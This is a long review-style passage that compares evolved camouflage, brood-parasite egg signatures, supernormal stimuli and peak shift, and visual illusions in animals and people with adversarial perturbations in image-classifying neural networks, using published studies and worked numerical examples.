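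The moths' diversity also nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.53 on one measure. In a second set of controls, a computer applied selection based on the jays' average success with moths of a given camouflage, regardless of how common the pattern was. These moths came to match the background better than those the jays hunted, but were less diverse. The difference suggests that the jays tended to overlook rare patterns, which gave those patterns an advantage.

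The jays were more likely to miss one of the best-camouflaged moths if it looked unlike the last moth they had found. Biologists attribute such failures to a searching image, a temporary focus on the features of recently found prey. The screen still showed evidence of the missed moth. If the moths appeared in random order, the last one found did not help predict the next, and an ideal observer would have ignored it. This part of the moths' protection therefore came from a limit of the jays' attention rather than a lack of evidence.

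It would be hard to call an unusual moth pattern an adversarial perturbation, because its advantage depended on what the other moths looked like and would disappear once the pattern became common. The jays' accuracy also rose and fell in a cycle of about ten generations, which Bond and Kamil attribute to the birds searching for new features as the moths changed.

The jays evidently learned, since their accuracy stayed nearly constant within each run even as the moths became harder to find, and it improved from one run to the next. They did not evolve, because the same four birds took part throughout. People can also learn to break camouflage. Branch, Lewis and colleagues had earlier trained novices to judge whether a camouflaged scene contained a target, and in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* (2021) they found that viewers trained this way could also locate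 the target.

### Patterns evolved against networks

Talas, Fennell and colleagues (2019) replaced the predator with an artificial network in *CamoGAN*. They used a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator made patterns for a triangular target, and the discriminator learned to tell whether a picture of a natural background contained a target. As the discriminator improved, the generator had to produce better camouflage to avoid detection.

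According to UCLA Deep Vision's *CamoNet* (2024), a student project that built on this work, Talas and colleagues trained ten such pairs and extracted patterns after 500 to 10,000 training steps. People then searched for the triangles on a screen and clicked on them. The patterns from later in training were the hardest to find, and they did better than two standard kinds of camouflage, one in the background's average colour and one that imitated its mix of coarse and fine patterns. The generator learns from gradients computed through the discriminator, so the training steps aren't generations, although Talas and colleagues describe the process as a simulated evolutionary arms race.

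The generator had white-box access to the discriminator, so it could have found patterns that fooled only the discriminator. But its patterns also affected people, whereas perturbations made on standard networks hardly do. This is probably because the discriminator kept learning. A pattern that exploited only its current weaknesses would soon have failed, while a closer match to the background left less evidence for any viewer to use.

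In *Coevolution of Camouflage*, Reynolds (2023) simulated prey and predators evolving together. He began with 400 prey, each a disk whose texture came from a small computer program, and 40 predators, each a neural network with 3.2 million parameters. At every step, the computer placed three prey on part of a photograph, and three predators each guessed where the most conspicuous one was. If the best guess fell on a prey, that prey died and the other two produced its replacement by recombining their programs. If the worst guess missed every prey, the predator that made it starved if it had succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 attempts. A mutated copy of another predator then replaced it.

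The predators also learned during their lives from up to 500 pictures they had seen. A typical run lasted 12,000 steps. Each step replaced at most one prey, so the prey population turned over completely no more than 30 times. In an earlier version from 2011, a person played the predator for about 2,000 steps and clicked on the five most conspicuous of ten prey each time.

Reynolds tracked progress with a fixed copy of the original network. In two runs on fallen redwood leaves, the share of trials in which this copy missed the prey rose strongly until about step 5,000 and slowly after that. The two runs scored about equally well with textures that looked quite different. On difficult backgrounds, such as yellow flowers with large plain areas around them, perhaps only a third to a half of the runs succeeded. Reynolds admits that he chose most of the published examples by eye, and calls the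 work a kind of existence proof.

Hancock and Troscianko (2022) released *CamoEvo*, a toolbox that uses a similar procedure with human viewers, evolving patterns according to how long people take to find them.

| Study | Viewer | Length of the search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Kamil | Four blue jays, which learned | 100 generations of 200 moths, three times | Match to background up 29%, diversity up 95% |
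| Talas and colleagues | A network, trained alongside the patterns | Up to 10,000 training steps | People found later patterns harder to locate |
| Reynolds | 40 networks, which learned and evolved | Typically 12,000 steps, or at most 30 turnovers | Effective camouflage on some backgrounds, partly judged by eye |
| Hancock and Troscianko | People | 10 to 30 generations | Patterns significantly harder to detect |

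*The Camouflage Machine* combined an evolutionary search with deep learning to find the hardest and easiest patterns to see, and confirmed the results with people. Networks can evidently help to find camouflage that works on human viewers. Nobody had established whether they rank natural patterns as animals do, so Arias, Behrendt and colleagues, in *Testing the equivalency of human “predators” and deep neural networks*, compared people with six networks on hidden moths.

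Selection by a viewer can produce good camouflage quickly, within a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of displays. These experiments provide weaker evidence on whether it would produce adversarial patterns, because the prey could change their whole appearance and blending in was the most direct way to survive. To test for something closer to an adversarial perturbation, experimenters would have to prevent the prey from hiding, for example by limiting how much each pattern could differ from a conspicuous starting pattern, and then see whether the jays still made mistakes.

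### Egg signatures

Birds that face a brood parasite show the clearest evolved counter-measure in this field. In southern Zambia, the cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of four warbler species. The most common host, the tawny-flanked prinia, lays eggs whose colours and markings differ greatly between females. These differences act as individual signatures, so a foreign egg that might go unnoticed in one nest stands out in another.

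Researchers test the defence by replacing one of a host's eggs with a foreign one and checking whether she rejects it. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* reports such trials for three hosts, including prinia results that Spottiswoode and Stevens had first published in 2010:

| Host | Trials | Foreign eggs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 125 | 63 (50%) |
| Red-faced cisticola | 59 | 33 (56%) |
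| Rattling cisticola | 37 | 23 (62%) |

Trials with prinias have often used other prinias' eggs as the foreign eggs. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* explains that these are easy to obtain, avoid the drawbacks of artificial eggs and range from close matches to obvious mismatches. The 50% therefore measures how well prinias recognise a foreign egg, not how often the cuckoo finch succeeds.

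Differences in colour and pattern explained 26.7% of the variation in whether prinias rejected an egg. Colour accounted for 38% of the explained variation, and three measures of pattern accounted for the rest. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* found that, in later trials, prinias were more likely to reject eggs that differed from their own in colour or in how much of the shell the markings covered. The spread of the markings had a similar but statistically uncertain effect. All three features varied continuously across the population, with no sign of separate types.

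### Eggs or eyes

A prinia can make fewer mistakes by getting better at noticing small differences, or prinias as a species can by laying more varied eggs. A simple model shows the effect of egg variation alone. Suppose a female compares three independent features and accepts an egg only if all three fall within her tolerance. If a foreign egg passes on each feature 79% of the time, she accepts 0.79³, or about 49%, of foreign eggs, close to the observed half. If the differences between females' eggs then double while her vision and tolerance stay the same, and those differences follow a normal distribution, a foreign egg passes on each feature 47% of the time and she accepts only 10%.

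Halving a female's tolerance would have the same effect on foreign eggs, but she would also throw out more of her own, because they vary slightly. More variation between females doesn't increase these mistakes. In ideal-observer terms, the signature adds evidence that would otherwise be missing, so even an unremarkable visual system can make the right choice.

The signatures also make the parasite's task harder because it cannot adjust its egg to each female. Any attacker faces a similar difficulty when it has to fool several viewers.

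There is also evidence that the eggs of both host and parasite are still evolving. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares photographs of 414 eggs of the prinia, the host, and 162 of the cuckoo finch, the parasite, from 1970 to 2020. It focuses on the complexity of the markings because this gave a clear prediction. Prinia eggs have more complex markings, so cuckoo finch eggs should become more complex as they evolve to match, and prinia eggs should do the same as they evolve away. The paper concludes that cuckoo finch eggs have evolved rapidly but remain imperfect copies because prinia eggs keep changing too.

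This is good evidence that opponents shaped the inherited appearance of the eggs. Whether the rejection itself is inherited is less clear, because trials with foreign eggs show which eggs a female rejects but not how she came to recognise her own. She seems unlikely to inherit an image of the right egg, because signatures differ between females and each daughter's image would have to match the eggs she would later lay. She might more easily learn what her eggs look like, or compare the eggs in the nest and reject the odd one out. The tendency to inspect eggs and throw out a mismatch could still be inherited.

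An experimenter could test for learning by replacing each of a first-time mother's eggs as she laid it, so that she saw only foreign eggs, and later offering her one of her own. If she had learned the foreign pattern, she should reject her own egg. To test whether selection by the parasite made the tendency to reject eggs more common, the experimenter would instead need to compare the population with related ones that never faced the parasite.

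Even that comparison could mislead. Fulmer and Hauber (2022) point out in *A review of the cues used for rejecting foreign eggs* that the Eurasian blackbird strongly rejects eggs that don't look like its own, although cuckoos rarely if ever parasitise it. Its ancestors may have been parasitised more often, and the rejection may have persisted. It may equally have spread for another reason, such as keeping the nest free of foreign objects.

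## Supernormal stimuli and signals that exploit the receiver

A cuckoo finch's egg fools its host by closely resembling the host's own eggs. Animals also respond to some objects that do not closely resemble the real thing, and they respond to a few of these, called supernormal stimuli, more strongly than to the real thing. The mistake seems to come from how the animal decides rather than from missing evidence, so these objects are an obvious place to look for a natural parallel to adversarial perturbations.

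### Gull chicks and beer bottles

A newly hatched herring gull begs for food by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill. In 1947 the biologist Niko Tinbergen tested how the presence, colour and position of the patch affected the pecking. In 1950 he and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill.

The patch experiments are less solid than their fame suggests. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated and extended them in *Tinbergen revisited*. In a companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reposted, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's account of the results changed over the years and discussed whether his expectations had biased him. A news report in *Nature*, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, likened the study to an anecdote that grew more legendary with each retelling. Both papers are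 about the patch, so they don't directly count against the result with the striped rod. Later work found that inexperienced chicks peck at many different objects and that experience quickly narrows the response, so chicks may start with only a loose rule for what to peck.

Gwynne and Rentz's *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) reports that males of a large brown beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, tried to mate with short brown beer bottles in Western Australia. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the researchers then put four bottles side by side on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males in all mounted them, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male, found elsewhere, stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls the remains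 of many beetles around the more attractive bottles.

Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the male beetles responded to the bottle's brown colour and to light reflected from small bumps in the glass, which resembles the reflection from the pits on a beetle's back. The test did not include a female for comparison, so it shows that a bottle is enough to attract males but does not show whether they prefer it to a female.

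The bottle attracts beetles by accident. An object can easily satisfy a rule based on a few simple features, such as being brown and shiny, by chance, whereas random noise almost never produces an adversarial perturbation.

### Why the strongest response can lie outside experience

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, explain supernormal responses without assuming anything special about the animal's brain. They describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli a and b is

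a · b = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

where the sum runs over the receptors. Suppose an animal has learned, or evolved, to respond to a stimulus s₊ and to ignore another, s₋. Its response to a new stimulus s is then stronger the larger the value of

d(s) = s · s₊ − s · s₋

Take a pigeon that gets food for pecking at light of 550 nanometres and nothing for pecking at 560. Each receptor in its eye responds to a range of wavelengths, so the overlap between two colours falls gradually as they move apart. If their wavelengths differ by Δ nanometres, let the overlap be exp(−Δ²/400), a convenient bell-shaped curve:

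| Test colour (nanometres) | Overlap with 550 (rewarded) | Overlap with 560 (unrewarded) | Difference, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 540 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 530 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 520 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The difference is largest near 540, a colour that never brought the pigeon any food. Compared with 550, it is somewhat less like the rewarded colour but much less like the unrewarded one. This displacement of the strongest response is called peak shift. H. M. Hanson measured it in pigeons in 1959 and found that the peak moved further when the two training colours were closer together. The example shows the same pattern, since the peak moves by less than one nanometre when the unrewarded colour is 590.

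Chicks do not follow this pattern. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports a smaller shift after the birds learned a fine discrimination than after a coarse one, so overlap alone cannot determine the size of the shift.

Changing a stimulus's wavelength mostly redistributes a constant amount of stimulation among the receptors. Changing its intensity changes the total, and the response then has no peak. Suppose the rewarded stimulus s₊ and the unrewarded stimulus s₋ differ only in four receptors, each activated at 0.6 by s₊ and 0.4 by s₋. Then d, the overlap with s₊ minus the overlap with s₋, is 0.32 for s₋ and 0.48 for s₊, but it reaches 0.80 when all four receptors are fully active. Rats behaved much like this when trained to respond to noise at either 78 or 87 decibels and not at the other level. Their responses rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whether the rewarded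 level was the louder or the quieter.

Some preferences in nature fit the same rule. Herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two grey egg dummies, though they did not reliably prefer a white one. Ringed plovers preferred eggs with black speckles on white to eggs like their own, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. This may be because plovers came to recognise eggs by distinguishing them from brownish sand and gravel, and an egg with higher contrast differs more from that background. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this explanation provisional, because the plover experiment tested no other dummies. Male zebra finches learn to tell the sexes apart by looking at their parents, and prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

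Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses, and similar patterns whether a response was learned or inherited. They also found that on dimensions like wavelength the strongest response is only slightly stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus, and that large increases come mainly from changes in intensity. The near doubling of d in the table can therefore be used to predict which colour should draw the strongest response, but not the size of the difference.

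### Hidden preferences in artificial networks

Peak shift may also help to explain ornaments. Darwin proposed that long tails and bright colours evolved because females preferred them, but he did not explain the preference. R. A. Fisher argued that females who choose long-tailed males have attractive sons. Amotz Zahavi argued that only a strong male can bear the burden of such an ornament, so the ornament indicates his quality.

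*Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (Enquist and Arak, 1993) offered a third explanation, that any mechanism for recognising a signal has "inevitable biases". Its model, described in detail in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (Kamo, 2000), was a network with a 6-by-6-cell retina, ten hidden units and one output. It was trained to accept a simple bird shape with a tail two squares long, representing a male of its own species, and to reject the same shape with a tail of one square. After training, the network responded more strongly to even longer tails, although the training had not selected for this. Researchers call such an unselected response a hidden preference.

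A year later, Enquist and Arak let the signals evolve too. Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, describe a network with 49 retinal cells, each sensitive to red, green and blue, and 15 hidden units. The signal was a 5 by 5 grid of colours, so it had 75 adjustable numbers. The network saw it in different positions and orientations, and had to tell it from other patterns. The score was

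average response to the signal − average response to the other patterns

The program mutated the network 100 times, keeping any improvement, then did the same with the signal. It repeated this cycle 500 times. The signals started as random patterns and evolved purer, brighter colours and marked symmetries. Enquist and Arak argued that a symmetrical pattern is easier to recognise because it looks the same from several orientations.

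Bullock and Cliff found that progress had stopped after about 50 such cycles, or 5,000 variants of the signal. Some attacks on image classifiers use a similar number of queries, but in this model the same score decided whether mutant networks and mutant signals survived, so both gained from easier recognition. The model shows how a receiver's biases can shape a signal, but not how a signal can evolve against the receiver's interests.

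### How much depended on the training

Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa tried to reproduce the long-tail result and could not. They evolved a population of 20 networks for 10,000 generations. In each generation, every network judged 150 images: 50 of its own species, 50 of the other and 50 drawn from a set of 20 random patterns. The ten best networks each left two copies, with mutations. At the end, the networks accepted the tail of two squares 98.1% of the time and the tail of one square 2.6% of the time. They often accepted a tail of three squares, but significantly less often than a tail of two.

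Acceptance was already at 98.1%, which left little room for a stronger response, but this ceiling can't explain the result because acceptance was lower for the longest tail. Kamo suspects that Enquist and Arak stopped training too early, selected too weakly or used random patterns that were too sparse. When he gave the networks random patterns with only two filled squares in one variation, they accepted a bird with overlong wings nearly as often as the correct one, presumably because having more filled squares had become a useful cue.

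A receiver's preference for larger inputs depends on what it has had to reject. If every wrong input is smaller or fainter than the right one, its response can keep rising with size. A few harmful encounters with inputs that are too large could give the preference an upper limit.

The symmetry result was less robust. Bullock and Cliff reproduced it with the original rotations of 90 degrees, but when they added rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, the signals became much more uniform, with patches of a single bold colour. Signals that started out perfectly symmetrical also lost their structure. The networks' preference was for uniformity, which looked like a preference for complex symmetry when only four orientations were used. The bold colours may also come partly from the mutation procedure, which set out-of-range values to the nearest limit and so tended to leave colours at the extremes.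 Other critics argued that networks with so few units need not behave like the recognition systems of real animals.

Ghirlanda and Enquist later answered part of this. Their overlap rule does not depend on a particular network, and it agrees with much of the data from living animals. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) simulated signals and receivers evolving together, and argued that biases in recognition can promote costly, exaggerated signals. Kamo had already found in his thesis that signals became more exaggerated when each generation of networks learned to recognise them afresh than when it inherited that recognition.

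The pigeon example suggests how relearning could drive exaggeration. Suppose a species signals at 550 nanometres and a similar species at 560. Receivers that learn to tell them apart respond most strongly to a colour about 9 nanometres below 550, further from the similar species' signal. If the signal evolves to that point, the next receivers learn the new colour and respond most strongly another 6 nanometres away. In the following round, the shift is another 4. The steps shrink as the two signals become easier to distinguish, and the signal's drawbacks for the sender could stop the exaggeration earlier.

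The case for exaggeration has therefore held up better than the case for symmetry. Calling the bias "inevitable" was too strong, because Kamo's networks learned the same task without it.

### Ornaments that borrow an existing response

Sensory exploitation is the evolution of a signal that takes advantage of a response the receiver already had for another reason. The best-known visual example is the guppy, a small freshwater fish whose females generally prefer males with larger and more strongly coloured orange spots. In *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002) asked whether the males were in effect mimicking fruit. They found that guppies of both sexes were attracted to orange objects outside any mating context. A preference that evolved only to help females choose mates would not explain the males' attraction.

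Other ornaments seem to exploit females' existing responses to things such as food or shelter. Males of some goodeid fish have a yellow band on the tail, and the females look for yellow worms to eat. Female fiddler crabs may approach the structures that courting males build because they offer refuge from predators. Zhu, Kim and Choe (2012), in *Is female preference for large sexual ornaments due to a bias*, point out that a preference for the presence of a structure and a preference for a larger one may have different origins, and tested the two separately. In the fish family that includes guppies and swordtails, video experiments suggested that one apparent preference for an ornament was a general preference for large males.

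A match between an ornament and a preference does not show which evolved first. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* contrasts sensory bias, in which the preference comes first, with cases in which the signal changes first and receivers adapt to it. Since biologists can't test extinct ancestors, they look for the preference in living relatives whose males lack the ornament. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* applies this method to several finch species. The more of these relatives share the preference, the stronger the evidence that it predates the ornament, because they are less likely to have each evolved it separately.

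Biologists have also tested hidden preferences in hearing. Phelps, Ryan and Rand (2001), in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs*, combined neural networks with experiments on female frogs to study how evolutionary history shapes mate choice. A response left over from an ancestor's signals would be another source of bias unrelated to present benefits.

### Whether receivers evolve resistance

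If a male ornament leads females to mate at times or with males they would otherwise avoid, and they leave fewer offspring as a result, selection should favour females who respond less to it. In 1998, Brett Holland and William Rice proposed that this leads to a cycle called chase-away selection, in which females evolve a higher threshold for responding and males evolve a more extreme ornament to exceed it. The females' higher threshold would be close to an evolved defence.

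*The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* reports conflicting empirical results on whether sexual selection changes preferences that began as sensory biases. Endler and Basolo (1998) argue that such biases do not stay fixed, because populations vary in their sensory properties and nervous systems keep evolving as conditions change. Receivers could therefore evolve resistance to an ornament that exploits a bias, but the bias may also change for reasons unrelated to the ornament.

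Comparing related species could help test chase-away selection, which predicts that females respond less to an ornament in species where males have long had it than in species where males never did. However, females in the first group might always have responded less, or those in the second might have come to respond more, so researchers need several related species to infer the direction of change. The eggs of prinias and cuckoo finches show a similar arms race more clearly, but the hosts' eggs are what changed, so they are weaker evidence of any change in the hosts' vision.

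Resistance can also do more harm than good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that orange objects bring a female guppy 20 units of food a week, and that orange spots lead her into unsuitable matings that do as much harm as losing 6 units. If she ignored half of all orange objects, she would avoid about 3 units of harm but lose 10 units of food. If she ignored orange only when choosing a mate, she could avoid all 6 units of harm and lose no food. This suggests that selection would more often change the mating decision than the eye's sensitivity to orange. In guppies, however, the responses to orange food and orange mates appear to be genetically linked, which could slow their separation. *Endless forms of sexual selection* points out that biases can arise anywhere from the retina to later stages of processing, and that later stages are generally more flexible.

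A signal can also exploit an existing response without harming the receiver, and only harmful signals select for a defence. For example, if males with stronger orange spots make better fathers, females benefit from preferring them, even if the preference began as an attraction to fruit.

### The same direction, at a different distance

The overlap rule makes the relation to adversarial perturbations fairly precise. We can rewrite it as

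d(s) = s · (s₊ − s₋)

This is a linear classifier whose weights are s₊ − s₋. The most efficient perturbation moves the stimulus along those weights, and a supernormal stimulus lies on the same line, beyond s₊. In this sense both exploit the same decision rule.

Supernormal stimuli involve much larger changes than adversarial perturbations. If an egg fills 5% of a 224 by 224 colour picture, raising each of its pixel values by 0.3 makes a change of length 26, which anyone can see. Much smaller changes can overdrive single sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, though perhaps without changing what the monkey sees. Signals can also be exaggerated along few dimensions, such as tail length alone, so selection needs little search. Members of a species inherit similar rules or learn them from similar examples, so one long tail can work on nearly every female, whereas an adversarial perturbation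 may work on only one brain.

A supernormal response does not imply weakness to small changes. Suppose the animal responds whenever d is above the value midway between s₊ and s₋. No decision boundary can be further from both, so this animal is as robust to small changes in s₊ and s₋ as any animal that tells them apart could be. It still responds most strongly to stimuli far beyond s₊.

Resistance to exaggerated signals could make small changes more harmful. In the example with four receptors, the midway threshold is 0.40 and s₊ scores 0.48. If females evolved a threshold of 0.46 to avoid responding too readily, a change a quarter as large would make them reject a genuine s₊.

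## Visual illusions

People looking at a visual illusion usually know what the object is but misjudge its length, brightness or movement, whereas a gull chick that pecks at a striped rod has chosen the wrong object. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines a visual illusion as an image that produces a percept inconsistent with physical measurements of the scene. Researchers usually mean a mismatch that lasts as long as the person looks and that most observers share, which excludes lapses of attention.

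Some people describe illusions as the adversarial examples of human vision. If they are right, illusions are evidence that evolution left our vision at least partly undefended. Whether they are right depends largely on what causes illusions.

### One grey, two appearances

In simultaneous contrast, two identical grey squares lie on different backgrounds, and the square on the dark background looks lighter. The light a surface sends to the eye is its illumination multiplied by its reflectance, the share of light it reflects. For example, each square might send 40 units of light, the dark background 20 and the light background 80. A viewer who assumes that both backgrounds are the same material under different lighting should conclude that the square on the dark background has twice its background's reflectance and the other square has half, a fourfold difference between the squares. People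 see a much smaller difference, as they would if they attributed only a little of the contrast between the backgrounds to lighting.

An explanation from neural coding needs no assumption about lighting. Early visual neurons respond to differences between a spot and its surroundings, and nearby activity scales their responses down. FLODOG, a model of human brightness perception, combines filters of this kind with such scaling. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) uses it as a benchmark. In a toy version of the scaling, the light from the square is divided by the sum of the background light and 20. The response is then 40/(20 + 20), or 1.0, on the dark background and 40/(80 + 20), or 0.4, on the light one.

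These explanations are compatible, because the brain could correct for lighting by scaling neurons' responses according to nearby activity. But the scaling might instead exist only to keep neurons within their limited range of response, in which case the illusion would be a side effect of that limit.

### Motion that looks too slow

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, worked out the inference explanation in detail for movement. Their model assumes that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. It combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a prior expectation on new evidence. For a pattern of stripes moving at speed v, the best estimate is

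v* = v × E/(E + k)

Here E is the strength of the evidence, which grows with the square of the contrast, and k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the speeds the observer expects. If E is 16 times k at a contrast of 40%, the stripes should appear to move at 94% of their true speed. At a contrast of 10%, E equals k, so they should appear to move at half their true speed. In experiments, people consistently see the fainter of two patterns as slower.

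The same rule can change the apparent direction of movement. An edge, like a dazzle stripe, shows only movement at right angles to itself, so a thin rhombus, whose sides are nearly parallel, gives strong evidence along one axis and weak evidence along the other. If the sides meet at 20 degrees, the evidence differs by a factor of 32. If E is 1,940k along the strong axis and 60k along the weak one at high contrast, the estimate is nearly correct. At a tenth of the contrast, both values fall to a hundredth, and the estimate keeps 95% of the movement along the strong axis but only 38% along the weak one. A rhombus moving at 50 degrees to the strong axis then appears to move about 25 degrees closer to that axis. If the sides meet at right angles, the evidence is equal along both axes, so the rhombus seems slower at low contrast but keeps its direction.

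Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the directions of motion they reported shifted much as the model predicted. No value of the parameter k would make the model judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. However, Weiss and colleagues adjusted k by hand for each experiment and had no direct evidence for the assumption that slow movement is more common. The simple model also failed to match in detail how perceived speed depends on contrast.

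If the assumption is correct, the illusion is part of the best available strategy. For example, relying on the assumption halves the average squared error when the noise and the real speeds have equal variance. An ideal observer with the same noisy measurements would therefore see the illusion too, but a tiny adversarial perturbation would not fool it. Selection for accurate vision would preserve such an illusion.

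The conditions for this illusion also occur naturally, without an adversary. Fog lowers contrast, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that the apparent slowing may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. In the waterfall illusion, which is also natural, someone stares at falling water for a while and the rocks beside it then seem to drift upwards. The usual explanation is that neurons tuned to downward movement have adapted and respond less. If upward and downward neurons normally both fire at 10 spikes per second when nothing moves, and the downward ones fall to 7, the imbalance signals upward movement.

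### A rival account of the Rotating Snakes

Rotating Snakes is a still picture of rings that most people see turning. Each ring repeats black, blue, white and yellow elements in that order, and a version in greys also produces the illusion. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) explains it with standard motion detectors whose responses saturate, or level off as the input grows.

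When the picture appears, or the eye jumps, the detectors respond to the sudden change. In an invented example, four detectors give +9, −3, −3 and −3, where the sign shows the direction. The total is zero, so nothing seems to move. If saturation limits every response to 5, the total becomes −4, and the viewer sees movement in the negative direction. The model has no adjustable parameters. It also predicts a weak illusion in the opposite direction for certain greys, which Bach and Atala-Gérard had already observed in people.

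This is evidence against the view that every illusion is a best guess about the world, because the model contains no expectations about what usually moves. However, the model is one of five for this illusion, and a saturating response may be a sensible way to encode a wide range of inputs.

### What other animals see

*Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that cats and fish also respond to the Rotating Snakes illusion. *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) are susceptible to the Kanizsa's triangle illusion* reports that dogs respond to a figure in which notched discs suggest a triangle that is not drawn.

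The evidence on geometrical illusions is more mixed. Bánszegi, Rosetti and colleagues (2024), in *Response to geometrical visual illusions in non-human animals*, combined 45 studies of 534 animals from 26 species. Of 74 experiments, 32 found the human illusion, 11 found the opposite effect and 31 found no significant effect. Birds showed the largest effects. The counts of experiments support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that animals generally perceive these illusions. The paper also averages effect sizes without regard to direction, so chance differences either way increase the average. Studies with more animals found smaller effects.

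A negative result may mean only that the animal did not understand the task, but the opposite effects are harder to explain that way. *Forest before the trees in the aquatic world* also notes that some species perceive certain illusions very differently from people, which is evidence against all vertebrates sharing one set of perceptual mechanisms.

### Illusions compared with adversarial perturbations

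| | Visual illusion | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an unperturbed original? | Usually not | Yes, an image the system classifies correctly |
| Does the object's category change? | Rarely | Yes |
| Do observers share the effect? | Most people do | Varies greatly between systems |
| Does knowing about it remove it? | No | A standard classifier cannot be told |

Removing whatever causes an illusion gives us an original to compare it with, but the change is usually large. For example, suppose the backgrounds in a simultaneous contrast illusion fill 80% of a 224 by 224 colour picture. Shifting each background by 0.3 to make them the same grey produces a change of length 104, more than three times the budget of 30 that changed most of people's reports in earlier experiments.

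Kanizsa's triangle is a partial exception to the difference in category, because people see an object that isn't there. The difference in sharing also has exceptions. People vary in how strongly they experience motion illusions, and they disagreed about the colours of "The Dress", a widely circulated photograph. Some adversarial perturbations also transfer well between similar networks. The effect of knowledge is the hardest to compare, because the experiments on people described earlier did not test whether explaining a perturbation removes its effect.

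### Are illusions the adversarial examples of human vision?

*Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) provides the best evidence for the claim. The researchers wanted to produce illusions automatically, but judged that perturbations designed on convolutional networks were not useful for designing compelling ones. They instead used the gradients of Bayesian models of human vision to find images that the models misjudge. They describe the results as "adversarial examples" that transfer to people. The procedure is the same as in a transferred attack, except that the model used to design the images is better. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that illusions and adversarial examples can both reveal how a system processes its input, and that adversarial examples may work by being unlike natural images.

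Borji objects that illusions take skill and effort to create, while one step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. The objection is weak because illusion designers have had to work without a gradient, and the Bayesian models show that a gradient makes illusions easier to design.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) objects more strongly, concluding that "None of the visual illusions we know are adversarial examples", because adversarial perturbations work on almost any photograph, whereas illusions need particular arrangements of shapes or a particular viewpoint. The paper allows that a true adversarial example for people, if one existed, might count as a new kind of illusion.

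The paper also proposes a test called the crocodile conjecture, which holds that no change of at most 0.01 per pixel value will make people classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, such a change has a length of at most 3.9, about an eighth of the budget of 30. The paper acknowledges that the answer is strictly unknown, but argues that people rely on shape, which a tiny change can't alter much.

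The objection about generality seems to refute the literal claim. An adversarial perturbation must be optimised against a model of vision, and it must also be a small change to an image that people otherwise identify correctly. Illusions show that human vision makes systematic errors, but they do not show that small changes can make people misidentify objects, so they are poor evidence against an evolved defence. Most illusions are not made by an opponent, although dazzle patterns on moving prey might be an exception.

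### Networks that see illusions, or recognise them

*Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), an early study by Alexander Gomez-Villa's group, tested small networks trained to remove noise, remove blur or correct colours in natural images. It reports that versions of these networks reproduced five common illusions, and that the training task affected which ones appeared. Nobody had trained the networks to imitate people, so the illusions were by-products of learning to restore images.

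Results for the Rotating Snakes illusion are less consistent. Watanabe and colleagues trained PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, on footage that visitors to Disney World recorded with cameras on their caps. When they showed it 20 identical frames of the illusion, it predicted rotation in the direction people see, and almost none for similar pictures that look still to people. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, retrained the same design ten times from different random starts. The networks varied greatly in whether they showed the illusion, and none showed it for the grey version.

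Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten other motion models, shifting the picture to imitate eye movements. Only one, modelled on human motion processing, reproduced the rotation even partly. It responded correctly to grey and blue-yellow rings and hardly responded to control pictures with the elements rearranged, but it often predicted the wrong direction for red-green rings.

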